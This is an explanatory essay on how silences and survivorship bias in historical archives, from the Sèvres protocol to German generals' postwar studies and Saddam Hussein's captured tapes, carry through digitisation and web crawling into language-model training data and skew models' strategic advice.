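# How gaps and biases in the written record of high-stakes decisions shape the advice of AI models

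## How does a decision enter the written record, and how does a model come to read it?

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. They learn to do this from a training corpus, a huge body of text that comes mostly from the web but also includes books, newspapers and official papers. A model's advice on war, diplomacy or business strategy therefore depends a good deal on the written record, meaning the surviving, accessible files, transcripts, memoirs, histories and news about past decisions.

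The written record is a poor sample of the decisions people have made. Officials leave some things unwritten, governments lock papers away or burn them, and historians write about some events far more often than others. A skew is a systematic gap between the decisions people made and what the record contains about them. Historians and archivists have described skews for decades, and experiments show that slanted text can bias a model. Whether the record explains the strategic advice models give is still in dispute.

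### The Sèvres agreement of 1956

In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Three months later representatives of Britain, France and Israel met in secret at a villa in Sèvres, outside Paris, and planned a war against him. The historian Avi Shlaim reconstructed the three days of talks from documents, diaries, memoirs and interviews in *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* (1997). Under the plan, Israel would attack towards the canal on 29 October. Britain and France would then call on both armies to withdraw, and on Egypt to accept a temporary foreign occupation of key positions along the canal. They included the occupation because Egypt could not possibly accept it. When Egypt refused, Britain and France would attack, ostensibly to protect the canal.

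The plan exists on paper because the Israeli prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, did not trust the British and wanted a signed document that would hold them to their part. Officials drafted one in the villa's kitchen, and a secretary typed three copies. The two British officials present, Patrick Dean and Donald Logan, had no warning that there would be a written document, but they thought the summary was accurate, and Dean signed it subject to his government's approval.

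Their prime minister, Anthony Eden, was dismayed and sent both men back to Paris the next day to ask the French and the Israelis to destroy their copies. They spent hours behind a locked door in the French foreign ministry and came home with a refusal. Eden then ordered officials to bring every British copy to Downing Street to be destroyed. The French lost their copy. The Israeli copy stayed locked in Ben-Gurion's archive until 1996, when Israel let the makers of a BBC documentary photocopy it after Britain and France confirmed in writing that they did not object.

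For years, then, the public record contained a denial and no document that contradicted it. On 20 December 1956 Eden told the House of Commons that "there was not foreknowledge that Israel would attack Egypt", a statement that the historian Alistair Lexden (2016), who otherwise defends Eden, calls untrue. Participants later revealed the plan in their memoirs. Even the US government's official documentary history relies on these memoirs. The Office of the Historian's *373. Editorial Note* describes the agreement "according to several of the participants" and cites two memoirs from 1976 for its terms.

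### Four moments of silence

In *Silencing the Past* (2015, first published in 1995), the historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot argues that silences enter history at four moments. People make sources when they write something down or leave some other trace. They make archives when they gather and keep those traces. They make narratives when they use material from the archive to tell a story. Finally, they decide in retrospect which stories matter, and Trouillot calls this the making of history in the final instance.

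Sèvres has silences at each of these points. On the evening of 23 October the French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, flew to London to settle terms with Eden and the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd. No officials attended, and there is no official record. Lloyd did write a minute for his own top-secret file, but according to Shlaim it covers only the canal talks at the United Nations and does not mention Sèvres even obliquely. The file therefore holds a genuine paper of the right date that omits the main business. Eden's order to destroy the British copies created a silence in the archive, as did Israel's forty years of secrecy, though that one was reversible. In the narratives, Israeli participants left out that the signed document had been Ben-Gurion's idea, presumably to make his part in the affair look smaller. As for significance, the document came out when it did because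 the war was famous enough for a broadcaster to want a film for its fortieth anniversary.

Trouillot warns that the moments are tools for analysis, not a description of how any particular account came about, and that they overlap in real time. Eden's speech to the Commons, for instance, is both a source for what the government said and a narrative of recent events by a man who took part in them. Separating the moments is useful in practice because silences differ in kind, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, opening a closed file helps if it contains the missing document, but not if the gap is a conversation that nobody recorded.

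Trouillot's best-known case is the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791, defeated the army Napoleon sent against them and founded an independent state in 1804. His chapter on it, *An Unthinkable History*, begins with a colonist named La Barre, who assured his wife in 1790 that a revolt was impossible and that freedom for the slaves was "a chimera". Most European observers could not conceive of a slave revolution even while one was going on, and the sources they left reflect the assumption that it could not happen.

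Later historians left out more. Trouillot finds "formulas of erasure" in general works. The *Penguin Dictionary of Modern History*, which covers 1789 to 1945, has no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue, and Eric Hobsbawm's book on the age of revolutions scarcely mentions the Haitian Revolution. Specialists could hardly omit it, but they tended to break it into small incidents or credit it to outsiders such as royalists, which Trouillot calls "formulas of banalization". Historians wrote little about the rebels' own early demands, which included three days a week to work their gardens and an end to the whip.

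This neglect occurred even though revolutionary France left plenty of documents about its colonies and the stakes were high. France lost more men in Saint-Domingue than at Waterloo, and its defeat there prompted the sale of Louisiana to the United States. Much of the silence therefore arose at the third and fourth moments, when historians with access to the evidence decided what belonged in the story. The silence was also limited to particular readers. Haitians had been writing histories of the revolution since the nineteenth century, and Daut and Kamugisha (2021), in *Beyond Trouillot*, connect those earlier historians' ideas with the welcome that Trouillot's book received from the North Atlantic profession it criticised. This matters for language models because a corpus can contain the relevant documents and still contain far more pages by people who thought them unimportant.

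Archivists now call Trouillot's idea archival silence, though he did not use the phrase himself. The Society of American Archivists defines it as a gap in the historical record that results from "the unintentional or purposeful absence or distortion of documentation". Few silences involve anyone as determined as Eden. Moss and Thomas's *Archival Silences* (2021) collects more ordinary causes from around the world. A fire in 1919 destroyed most of the colonial government's records in Malawi, and Ottoman state papers were sold to waste-paper merchants. After three Icelandic banks collapsed in 2008, an official commission found that government offices had kept poor records of their e-mails, minutes and spoken exchanges, and the commission then failed to file its own archive properly.

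### From the archive to the corpus

A document that survives all this must still pass through further stages, mostly run by people who are not historians, before it can affect a model. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, argue that training datasets are informal archives, whose builders choose what to take in, set the terms of access and lend authority to what they include. On this view, a developer who filters web pages is doing what archivists call appraisal, which means judging which papers are worth keeping.

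Paper records must be digitised before a model can read them, and the institutions that own them decide what to scan. One contributor to the volume by Moss and Thomas worries that scanning programmes favour an archive's treasures and that material nobody has digitised effectively does not exist. A few large projects can then supply much of the text available to a model. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) released a dataset of 242 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from public-domain books in Harvard's library, which Google had begun scanning in 2006. Another team built a model to reflect the world as of 1913, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that the Harvard collection made up 97.68% of its corpus. The Harvard books lean towards American publications, and the corpus had only English-language sources. Other material is scanned late or never. *Critical Confabulation*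 (2025) notes that historical documents on Black history and culture have generally been under-represented in digital collections.

Scanning also damages text. Papers Past, New Zealand's digitised newspaper archive, has a report of Eden's denial titled *British Collusion With Israel Denied*. The software that turns page images into text has broken up the sentence about collusion between Britain, France and Israel, leaving a gap in the middle of "France" and a string of stray letters after it. A human reader can repair that at a glance, but a search for the exact phrase would fail.

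At the next stage, copyright holders and courts influence what enters a corpus. Public-domain book collections mostly stop long before 1956, so developers can include the Suez memoirs of the 1970s only under a licence or through copying that the copyright holders may challenge. According to Desai and colleagues, the Pile, a dataset that many developers used, disappeared from its original website after a copyright complaint about the books in it.

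Most of the text is collected from the web, mainly by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies pages from across the internet. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its holdings at over 300 billion pages, with three to five billion more added each month, of which nearly half are usually in English. The collection omits pages a crawler cannot reach and anything that exists only in print. Shlaim's article is on a freely accessible university web page, but the study he relies on most, by the secretary of the Israeli delegation, appeared in 1991 as a book in Hebrew.

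Developers sometimes add collections to make up for the web's gaps, but these collections have limits too. *Common Corpus* (2025) gathers heritage texts in thirteen named languages, all European. A researcher studying Suez would also want texts in Arabic and Hebrew.

Developers then filter the collected pages for quality. OpenAI built the dataset for its early model GPT-2 from web pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. Other teams have kept pages that resemble Wikipedia. Desai and colleagues review evidence that filters of this kind select against writing from poorer, less educated and rural areas. They also describe a widely used dataset whose makers discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad words", which removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and text that mentions sexual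 minorities. These findings concern dialect and identity, and the same filters could well affect soldiers' diaries or diplomatic cables differently.

### What training does with the text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program takes a stretch of text from the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. Across the whole corpus, the procedure tries to make this sum as small as possible:

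−Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Every occurrence of a sentence adds its own terms to the sum, so a denial that a hundred newspapers printed counts about a hundred times as much as a meeting minute that exists in one file. Developers reduce this effect by deleting duplicates, partly because models are more likely to reproduce passages that appear many times in the training data. But deduplication works best on close copies, and a hundred retellings in different words will mostly remain. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the general pattern that model outputs over-represent whatever the training data over-represents.

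However, we can't tell what a model will answer by counting sentences in its training corpus. A model can learn from the same corpus that Eden denied foreknowledge and that historians regard the denial as false, and most of the passages that mention the denial may also mention the historians' view.

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, often using ratings of its answers by people or other models. The company and its raters decide, for example, whether an answer should mention that accounts conflict, or how firmly it should recommend a course of action. Although they can reward a model for being careful about Suez, they cannot reward it for citing a document that nobody knows exists.

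The last choices come when someone asks a question. Many systems use retrieval, searching a collection and giving the model documents to read along with the question, without changing the model. Whoever picks the collection can restore what the corpus lacks or narrow the record further. A search confined to Parliament's record would bring up Hansard (1956), where the government answers the charge of collusion by pointing to its earlier denials and explanations. The user's prompt also matters. Asking "Was Britain right to separate the two armies?" presupposes the cover story, which asking "Did Britain know in advance that Israel would attack?" does not.

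A model trained on today's web has the information to answer the open version correctly. If someone built a model like the 1913 one but ended its corpus in January 1957, that corpus would contain the official denials, the Opposition's accusations and some rumours from Paris. An honest answer would then be that the charge was unproven, and a better training method would not change that.

### Archives without an archivist

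The comparison with archives is most relevant to documentation. Archivists record who made a document, when and for what purpose, and who has kept it since. For example, King's College London's *Copy text of the Protocol of Sevres, 24 Oct 1956*, a catalogue entry for a three-page copy, gives the date, the three signatories and their offices, and the archive in Israel whose copy was reproduced. Desai and colleagues find that most pretraining datasets carry little or none of this information, and that their makers seldom explain what they left out or why. One exception is ROOTS, a corpus in 59 languages, whose makers documented many of their decisions and released a tool for searching it.

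The comparison between datasets and archives has limits, and Desai and colleagues accept some of them. Dataset builders want a model that performs well, not a record of the past, and they handle far more text than anyone could catalogue by hand. Real archives also fall short of their own standards. Moss and Thomas mention a Turkish catalogue that lists two English army captains under names so garbled that nobody can now identify them. Still, an archive's users can usually find out that a catalogue exists and complain about it.

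Outsiders cannot learn this much about most models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases, or groups of related models, against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The average score was 8.9. Only two of the 41 met the criterion for describing the mix of languages in the corpus, and only three met the one for its mix of subject areas. Later releases often disclosed less. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases in the same family and rose in six. Meta listed named sources and the share of each for its first Llama model, but the reports on its successors have no equivalent. The scoring is strict, since a partial statement receives no credit, but the sample is favourable because it includes only models whose weights (the internal numbers that training sets) anyone can download. Companies such as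 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide for themselves what to reveal about their closed models.

Fuller documentation would let outsiders see the skew but would not remove it. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, go further and advise developers to stop searching for a "representative" dataset, arguing that every collection encodes somebody's perspective. That seems right, and Trouillot would have agreed. But some collections are still better than others for a given purpose, and certain gaps matter much more when a model gives advice about wars and crises.

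Suez illustrates the four most important gaps and biases. Survivorship bias, the error of learning only from cases that passed some filter, is easy to commit here because many books cover the war, while few people remember the settlement with Egypt that Lloyd thought was a week away. One side's accounts dominate, because historians know the Sèvres talks mainly through British, French and Israeli sources, and Egypt took no part in them. Leaders' memoirs fill some of the gaps, but they present events as the leaders want them seen. Lloyd describes the meeting in his, but denies that it amounted to collusion. Secrecy can keep a decisive document from historians for decades, as it did with Ben-Gurion's copy of the Sèvres agreement, and a plan may never come to light if every copy is burned.

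## What is missing when quiet successes and failures go unrecorded?

Few people write books about disputes that end quietly, the way Selwyn Lloyd expected the Suez dispute to end, but these disputes are part of the evidence about which policies work. Statisticians worked on a similar problem involving aircraft during the Second World War, and their solution shows what a person must know to correct for missing cases.

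### Wald's aircraft

In the popular story, the American military examined bombers returning from raids in 1943, found many bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, and planned to add armour to the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told them to protect the engines instead. Most planes with damaged engines had not come back, so nobody could count their holes.

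The documents support only part of this. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, looked for the story's sources and found little beyond Wald's technical memoranda and some remarks by W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group. The memoranda contain no advice about armour. Casselman first treated most of the tale as plausible reconstruction, then added a postscript after learning of another note by Wallis. That note confirms that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most holes and that Wald reasoned otherwise. The picture usually shown with the story, an outline of a plane covered in red dots, is much more recent. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to Cameron Moll, a web conference speaker who made it around 2005.

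The memoranda were nearly lost. Wallis kept a box of the group's loose papers for more than thirty years, then gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American military research organisation. DePoy thought most of the papers were not worth keeping and saved only a package by Wald, which the centre published in 1980.

One example in Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, concerns 400 planes, of which 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, four have three, two have four and two have five. Wald wanted to know q, the chance that a plane survives a hit. He assumed that enemy fire caused all 20 losses and that earlier hits did not weaken a plane. If enemy gunners would have hit a plane twice, it then comes back with probability q², so the 20 planes that returned with two holes must be the survivors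 of a larger group of 20/q². The same reasoning applies to every number of hits, and the groups must add up to the 80 planes that did not come home untouched:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. Wald's method also estimates that about 12 of the 20 planes nobody could inspect fell to their first hit.

Wald compared parts of the plane by dividing each part's share of the holes on returning planes by its expected share of all hits. Suppose (these figures are invented) that engines should take 20% of all hits because of their exposed area, but have only 10% of the holes on returning planes. The chance of surviving an engine hit is then half the overall chance of surviving a hit, or about 43%.

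Both calculations need information from outside the sample of survivors. Wald knew how many planes had taken off, and he could not have solved his equation without that number. He also needed an estimate of where bullets would land. Without one, he could often find only a lower limit for the chance of surviving a hit on a given part. Diplomatic historians usually have less to work with, because nobody keeps a register of the disputes that might have become crises.

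### Firms that are no longer there

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, made a related argument about business in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by observing other organisations, but they can observe only those that survived, and books and the business press focus on the most successful. Denrell shows that a risky practice can look beneficial among survivors even if it is unrelated to performance among all organisations, including those that failed.

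Suppose a hundred cautious firms each earn a return of 5%. Another hundred stake everything on a single product, and fifty of them earn 25% while the other fifty lose 15% and close. The average return is 5% in both groups. But a few years later, an observer will find a hundred cautious firms earning 5% and fifty bold ones earning 25%, and may well conclude that boldness brings higher returns.

Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders persisted after early failures and won support from sceptics. Denrell reflected that failing spectacularly would take the same qualities. He makes a similar point about the common advice to focus on one core business, since Kodak and Xerox did that too.

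More complete records would solve only part of the problem. Denrell also argues that people call a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly, even if the behaviour was much the same. A training corpus that included every failed firm could therefore still mislead a model, because writers would have described the same choice differently depending on its outcome.

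Evidence from other areas of life suggests that failures often go unmentioned. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, 2026) reports that people underestimate failure in more than 30 areas, and that failure is underreported relative to success. The researchers searched about 2.4 million news articles, as well as social media and customer reviews, for mentions of success and failure in areas where they knew the real rates (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong*). According to a blog post also titled *The Failure Gap* (2026), the true failure rate averaged about 61%, while people guessed about 41%. The post also reports that glowing Amazon reviews of the painkiller Advil lowered people's estimates of how often it fails to work from 30% to 7%, when the true figure was 52%.

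This research is mostly about ordinary matters, such as medicines and sport, and most participants came from Western, educated populations. It includes no figures for diplomatic disputes. But the experiments show that a selective set of texts can change people's beliefs about how often something fails.

### Calculating the effect

Suppose that an action succeeds with probability p, and that successes and failures enter the written record at rates s and f. A reader who counts the recorded cases will find a success rate of

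sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a success is recorded with probability s and a failure with probability f. The odds of success in the record are then the true odds multiplied by s/f. If s and f are equal, the recorded odds are correct, even if both are small. If successes are twice as likely to be recorded as failures, the recorded odds are double the true odds.

In an invented example, a government responds firmly to 500 disputes and offers a compromise in 500 others, and each approach works half the time. Successful firm responses make good stories, so 80% of them are recorded. Successful compromises leave little to write about, so only 10% are recorded. For both approaches, 60% of failures are recorded.

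| Response | Successes | Recorded successes | Failures | Recorded failures | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 250 | 200 | 250 | 150 | 57% |
| Conciliatory | 250 | 25 | 250 | 150 | 14% |

A reader of this record would think that firmness works four times as often as compromise, although every entry is accurate.

A reader who knows the recording rates can correct for them by weighting each case by the number of real cases it represents. If 10% of the compromises that worked and 60% of those that failed were recorded, the 25 recorded successes represent 25/0.10 = 250 and the 150 recorded failures represent 150/0.60 = 250, which gives the true success rate of 50%. But a reader who thinks 20% of the successes were recorded would count 125 successes against 250 failures and estimate a success rate of 33%, while one who guessed 5% would estimate 67%.

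A researcher cannot tell from the record alone which guess is right. The same 25 successes and 150 failures could come from a world in which compromise worked only one time in seven and every outcome was equally likely to be recorded. Collecting more text of the same kind will not help, because a record ten times as large would have the same proportions. The researcher needs a separate list of cases that does not depend on how they turned out, like Wald's count of departing planes.

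### Crises that never begin

In the invented example, the number of disputes is fixed at 1,000, and the only problem is that some go unrecorded. Real governments also decide whether a dispute happens at all. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) examines how this affects evidence about deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to resist it.

Political scientists have reached very different conclusions about how often deterrence works in a crisis. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state came to the target's defence. They judged that the defender's threats succeeded in 34 of them. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein went through most of the same cases, accepted only ten as genuine tests of deterrence and found at most two successes. Both pairs used much the same definition of deterrence, so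 they appeared to disagree about how to interpret the historical evidence.

Fearon thinks it had a deeper cause. He distinguishes general deterrence, which prevents a state from making a challenge, from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop it from attacking after it has made one. Because leaders who make a threat and then back down can expect criticism at home, a state that only wants an easy gain will avoid challenging a defender it expects to fight. The states that go ahead anyway tend to be highly motivated, and another threat is unlikely to stop them.

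As a result, defenders tend to make their most credible threats in the crises where threats are most likely to fail. Lebow and Stein had excluded cases in which they found too little evidence that both sides were serious. If Fearon is right, this removed many of the opportunistic challengers that a threat could have deterred, so a low success rate would be expected among the remaining cases.

Fearon illustrates this with two crises. In 1914 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to reject. The Serbs mobilised almost immediately, which showed that they were willing to fight, but the Austrians had already taken that into account. In the Venezuelan dispute that he dates to 1903, Germany used gunboats to press Venezuela to pay its debts and did not expect the United States to intervene. Theodore Roosevelt gathered a large naval force in the Caribbean and issued veiled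 warnings. Germany accepted arbitration, though it was far from clear that Roosevelt would have gone to war.

Someone who studied only crises could conclude from such cases that credible threats are useless, or that alliances fail to deter. In Fearon's account, a more credible threat should still have a better chance of working in any single crisis. The misleading pattern appears only in comparisons between crises, because the challengers differ too.

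The argument's logic is stronger than its evidence. Lebow and Stein's count fits the theory but contains only ten cases, and Fearon's comparisons come from a few crises that he selected. The calculation in the previous example cannot correct the record here either. A government that considers an attack and drops the idea may leave a memorandum, but one that never considers it because defeat seems certain leaves no record, and there is no obvious way to count the wars it did not start. Fearon recommends building the choices that lead to a crisis into the theory, instead of treating crises as a biased sample that statistics could correct.

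### The near misses of 1983

Some cases do leave records, but governments keep them secret for years. This is common with nuclear near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not. Two of the best known happened within a few weeks of each other.

According to the National Park Service's biographical page *Stanislav Petrov*, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of the Soviet Oko early-warning system on 26 September 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very tense. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles and reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

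Petrov said his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm. The incident became public only in the 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defences, described it in his memoirs. Soviet commanders would probably have looked for confirmation from ground radars before ordering a launch, so popular accounts that credit Petrov with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war may be too simple.

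In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. The public learned of the scare around the end of the decade, largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain. The US government did not release a secret 1990 review of the scare until 2015. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders seriously feared an attack.

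The world had followed the Cuban missile crisis as it happened, but anyone who made a list of nuclear close calls in 1985 would have missed both of these incidents. Even with the facts available, it isn't obvious whether to count them as successes or failures. Petrov's alarm was a failure of the satellites and a success of human judgement, so analysts could cite it as evidence either that nuclear forces are dangerous or that the safeguards work.

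### How aviation records near misses

Civil aviation routinely collects reports of near misses. The American system grew out of an accident on 1 December 1974. TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and struck a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

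In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which accepts confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who file them. NASA removes identifying details before it adds reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person responsible files a report promptly.

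These rules give people a reason to report events they might otherwise keep to themselves. Aviation also has good records of how many flights take place, so analysts can compare accidents with uneventful flights. But near-miss reports are voluntary, and NASA warns against using them to estimate how often a problem occurs. A sudden increase in reports could mean that the problem has become more common or that more pilots are reporting it.

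Diplomacy has nothing comparable. An official who admits to a near miss may embarrass the government or reveal a weakness to an adversary, and rival states would struggle to agree on an organisation to fill NASA's role. Some of the method could still work inside one government, which could ask its officials for confidential reports and keep them secret for a fixed number of years.

### Survivorship in financial text

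Finance researchers have already asked whether survivorship bias affects language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 164 papers on financial uses of these models, published from 2023 to 2025. Only two papers (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias, while 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias, in which a model benefits from information that nobody had at the time of the decision.

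A researcher who tests an investment strategy only on companies that are on the stock market today will leave out those that went bankrupt or otherwise disappeared. If the missing companies performed worse, the strategy will appear more profitable than it would have been. Test questions for AI models have a similar weakness if researchers generate them from the news, because firms that quietly leave the market get little coverage. A model could then score well without ever having to recognise a company in trouble.

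Kong and colleagues reason that if pretraining text disproportionately covers large, famous and surviving firms, a model will learn something closer to the pattern among survivors than to the pattern in the whole market. They cite two findings consistent with this. Lee and co-authors found that models tend to favour the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicts, and Dimino and co-authors found that models are more confident about bigger firms.

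The first step in that argument is an assumption, and Kong and colleagues do not trace either preference to the training text. Company size is also different from survival. More is written about large companies, so some extra confidence could be justified, and a cautious investor might reasonably prefer them when the evidence is mixed. A more direct test would be to train two models on corpora that differ only in their coverage of failed firms, then ask both for advice about the same investments.

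### Do historians write too much about failure?

Historians might reply that they write more about failures than about quiet successes. They have written far more about the outbreak of war in 1914 than about the Balkan crises that the great powers contained in the preceding years. The same can happen in business, where the collapses of Enron and Lehman Brothers have inspired more books than most companies that stayed solvent.

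The reply is right that the skew can run in either direction. Fearon mentions several scholars who saw a problem with estimating the success rate of general deterrence from a sample of its failures. In the psychological research that Kara-Yakoubian describes, the tendency to underestimate failure weakened or even reversed where people had begun to discuss failure more openly, as with sexual misconduct after the #MeToo movement.

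But a record full of disasters can still favour one policy over another. If 90% of failures in the 1,000 invented disputes now entered the record, along with 30% of firm successes and 10% of successful compromises, the recorded success rate would be 25% for firmness and 10% for compromise. A reader would be far too pessimistic about both policies but would still prefer firmness.

The comparison changes if some failures attract more attention than others. If only 30% of failed compromises entered the record, and the other rates stayed the same, both policies would appear to succeed 25% of the time. In practice, a failed compromise can become famous. The Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, has served as a warning against concessions ever since. The July crisis of 1914 is used as a warning against firmness, though Fearon notes that many scholars blame Britain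 for not being firm enough, soon enough.

A researcher could measure some of these rates by drawing a random sample of disputes from a foreign ministry's daily cables, following each one to its end, and checking how many of the successes and failures appear in published histories. The result would apply only to one ministry and one period, and it would miss any dispute that never reached the cables.

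## Do the victors write military history?

A sample of one ministry's cables would show every dispute from one government's side. The old saying that the victors write history is true of some wars but not others. No Carthaginian account of the wars with Rome survives, so readers know Hannibal mainly through authors who wrote under Roman power. But Thucydides, still the main source for the Peloponnesian War, was a general on the losing side.

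Victors start with an advantage because they often hold the captured archives and decide when to publish. Some, like Churchill in his war memoirs, can also draw on official papers that rivals have not seen. Germany's defeat in 1945 and Iraq's in 2003 show when the losers' version becomes known despite this.

### German generals writing for the US Army

In July 1945 the US War Department sent a commission to Europe to question captured German commanders. The army's historians built on this by asking the prisoners to write studies themselves. According to *Holding down the Fort?* (Krug, 2009), the project had produced more than 2,500 studies by 1961, and at times over 600 former officers took part. Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff until 1942, ran the small Control Group that supervised the work from 1948.

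The officers had their own purpose from the start. That July the Americans secretly recorded three of them discussing how to answer the first questionnaires. Field Marshal Wilhelm Ritter von Leeb told the others to emphasise that the German officer had only done his duty. All three wanted the Americans to believe that Hitler alone was responsible for the catastrophe.

In March 1947 Field Marshal Georg von Küchler, whom a US military tribunal convicted of war crimes and crimes against humanity in October 1948, gave written guidelines to the writers at the Garmisch camp. He told them to write German war history, not American, and so create "a monument for our troops". He forbade them to incriminate superiors, comrades or subordinates, and required them to hand everything, including notes and drafts, to a German commission that checked it before the Americans saw it.

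In *Von den Besiegten lernen?* (2016), the same historian, writing under the later surname Howell, asks why the Americans let this happen. She points out in her conclusion that the American officers were younger and lower in rank than the famous generals they supervised, and few had held a comparable command. They were also short of qualified staff, so from 1946 they left most of the reviewing to committees of senior German officers. Many of the Americans shared the generals' view of Russians, and their editors usually let anti-Slavic passages stand. The historical office also faced budget cuts and advertised the studies to prove its usefulness. When Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, tried to end the project in 1947, General Eisenhower's support saved it.

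Halder's writers could also consult captured German army files that civilian historians could not see until the late 1950s. Howell argues that this gave them authority both as witnesses and as readers of the documents. But the advantage seems to have come fairly late. In its 1954 guide to the collection, the Historical Division of the United States Army, Europe, admitted that early contributors had relied largely on memory and that the supply of documents had improved only in recent months.

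American military schools put the studies on reading lists, the CIA and NATO's European headquarters received copies, and from 1957 specialist publishers could print them. In 1952 the army asked the Control Group to review its main field manual. Six German generals reviewed it, and the army adopted several of their recommendations in the 1954 edition.

Historians disagree about how much this changed American doctrine. Kevin Soutor says the studies greatly influenced plans for defending Europe. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Historische Rolle von Halder und seine Bewertung*, Robert Hutchinson likewise calls the German officers very important to army planners until nuclear weapons made the doctrine irrelevant. Krug is more cautious, because Soutor relies heavily on similarities between the German texts and the American manuals, and the army never reorganised its forces to match. Krug's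 view seems safer until someone works through the military schools' own files.

The effect on the public may have been larger. Smelser and Davies's *The Myth of the Eastern Front* traces how the generals' picture of an honourable army, separate from Nazi crimes, spread through bestselling memoirs and popular histories to war games and re-enactments. American newspapers and radio had covered the Soviet campaign closely during the war, but by the 1950s most people remembered little of it, and few other accounts competed with the generals' version. Scholars later documented the army's part in the war of extermination, but they wrote mostly for other scholars. Smelser and Davies compare the result with the "lost cause" legend of the Confederacy, which was also defeated but treated favourably in histories.

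Showalter (2009), reviewing their book in *The Myth of the Eastern Front*, calls this account incomplete and thinks the romance of the Eastern Front has more complicated cultural roots. According to an online encyclopedia article, also titled *The Myth of the Eastern Front*, he added that Soviet histories were dogmatic and remained untranslated, which left Western readers with the German view. If so, the German view prevailed in English partly because of choices made by the Soviet Union, which had done the most to defeat the German army.

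Hitler's generals shared his central misjudgement. As Megargee (2019) explains, they thought that one good blow would bring down the whole Soviet state. A strategist who read only the generals' accounts would wrongly conclude that the plan was sound and that professional soldiers could have beaten the Soviet Union if Hitler had left them alone.

### What Saddam Hussein's tapes revealed

Halder's group wrote after the event and for an audience, whereas Saddam Hussein's government recorded many of its meetings as they happened. American forces captured the tapes in 2003, along with a vast quantity of documents. *The Ghosts of Past Wars Live on in a Critical Archive* (Montgomery and Brill, 2019) estimates that the recordings run to about 2,000 hours. Only eleven minutes of private recordings of Hitler survive, and none of Stalin.

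The captured records have changed the debate about why deterrence failed in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. A common explanation blamed weak American signals, above all Ambassador April Glaspie's mild words to Saddam eight days before the invasion, and held that a clearer warning might have prevented the war. A student thesis, *Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War*, argues from the records that American policy affected Saddam's calculations much less than people had assumed. It quotes the historians Hal Brands and David Palkki, who found Saddam's view of the United States "consistently and virulently hostile".

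Palkki and two other researchers discussed the evidence at an event summarised in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010). Saddam invaded even though he believed that Washington had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s and might respond with nuclear weapons. His government prepared to evacuate parts of Baghdad.

This is less strange than it looks, because a threat deters only through the difference it makes. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an American attack at p₁ if he invades and p₀ if he does not, and that an attack would cost him C. The threat then gives him a reason to hold back worth

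(p₁ − p₀)C

With invented figures of 90% and 80%, that is a tenth of C. Sending more warships raises C, but a government may do better to lower p₀ by convincing him that he will be safe if he stays at home. Glaspie later said that Saddam was very hard to persuade because he thought the United States was irredeemably hostile. She had a motive to say this, since critics blamed her for the failure, but the captured records support her account.

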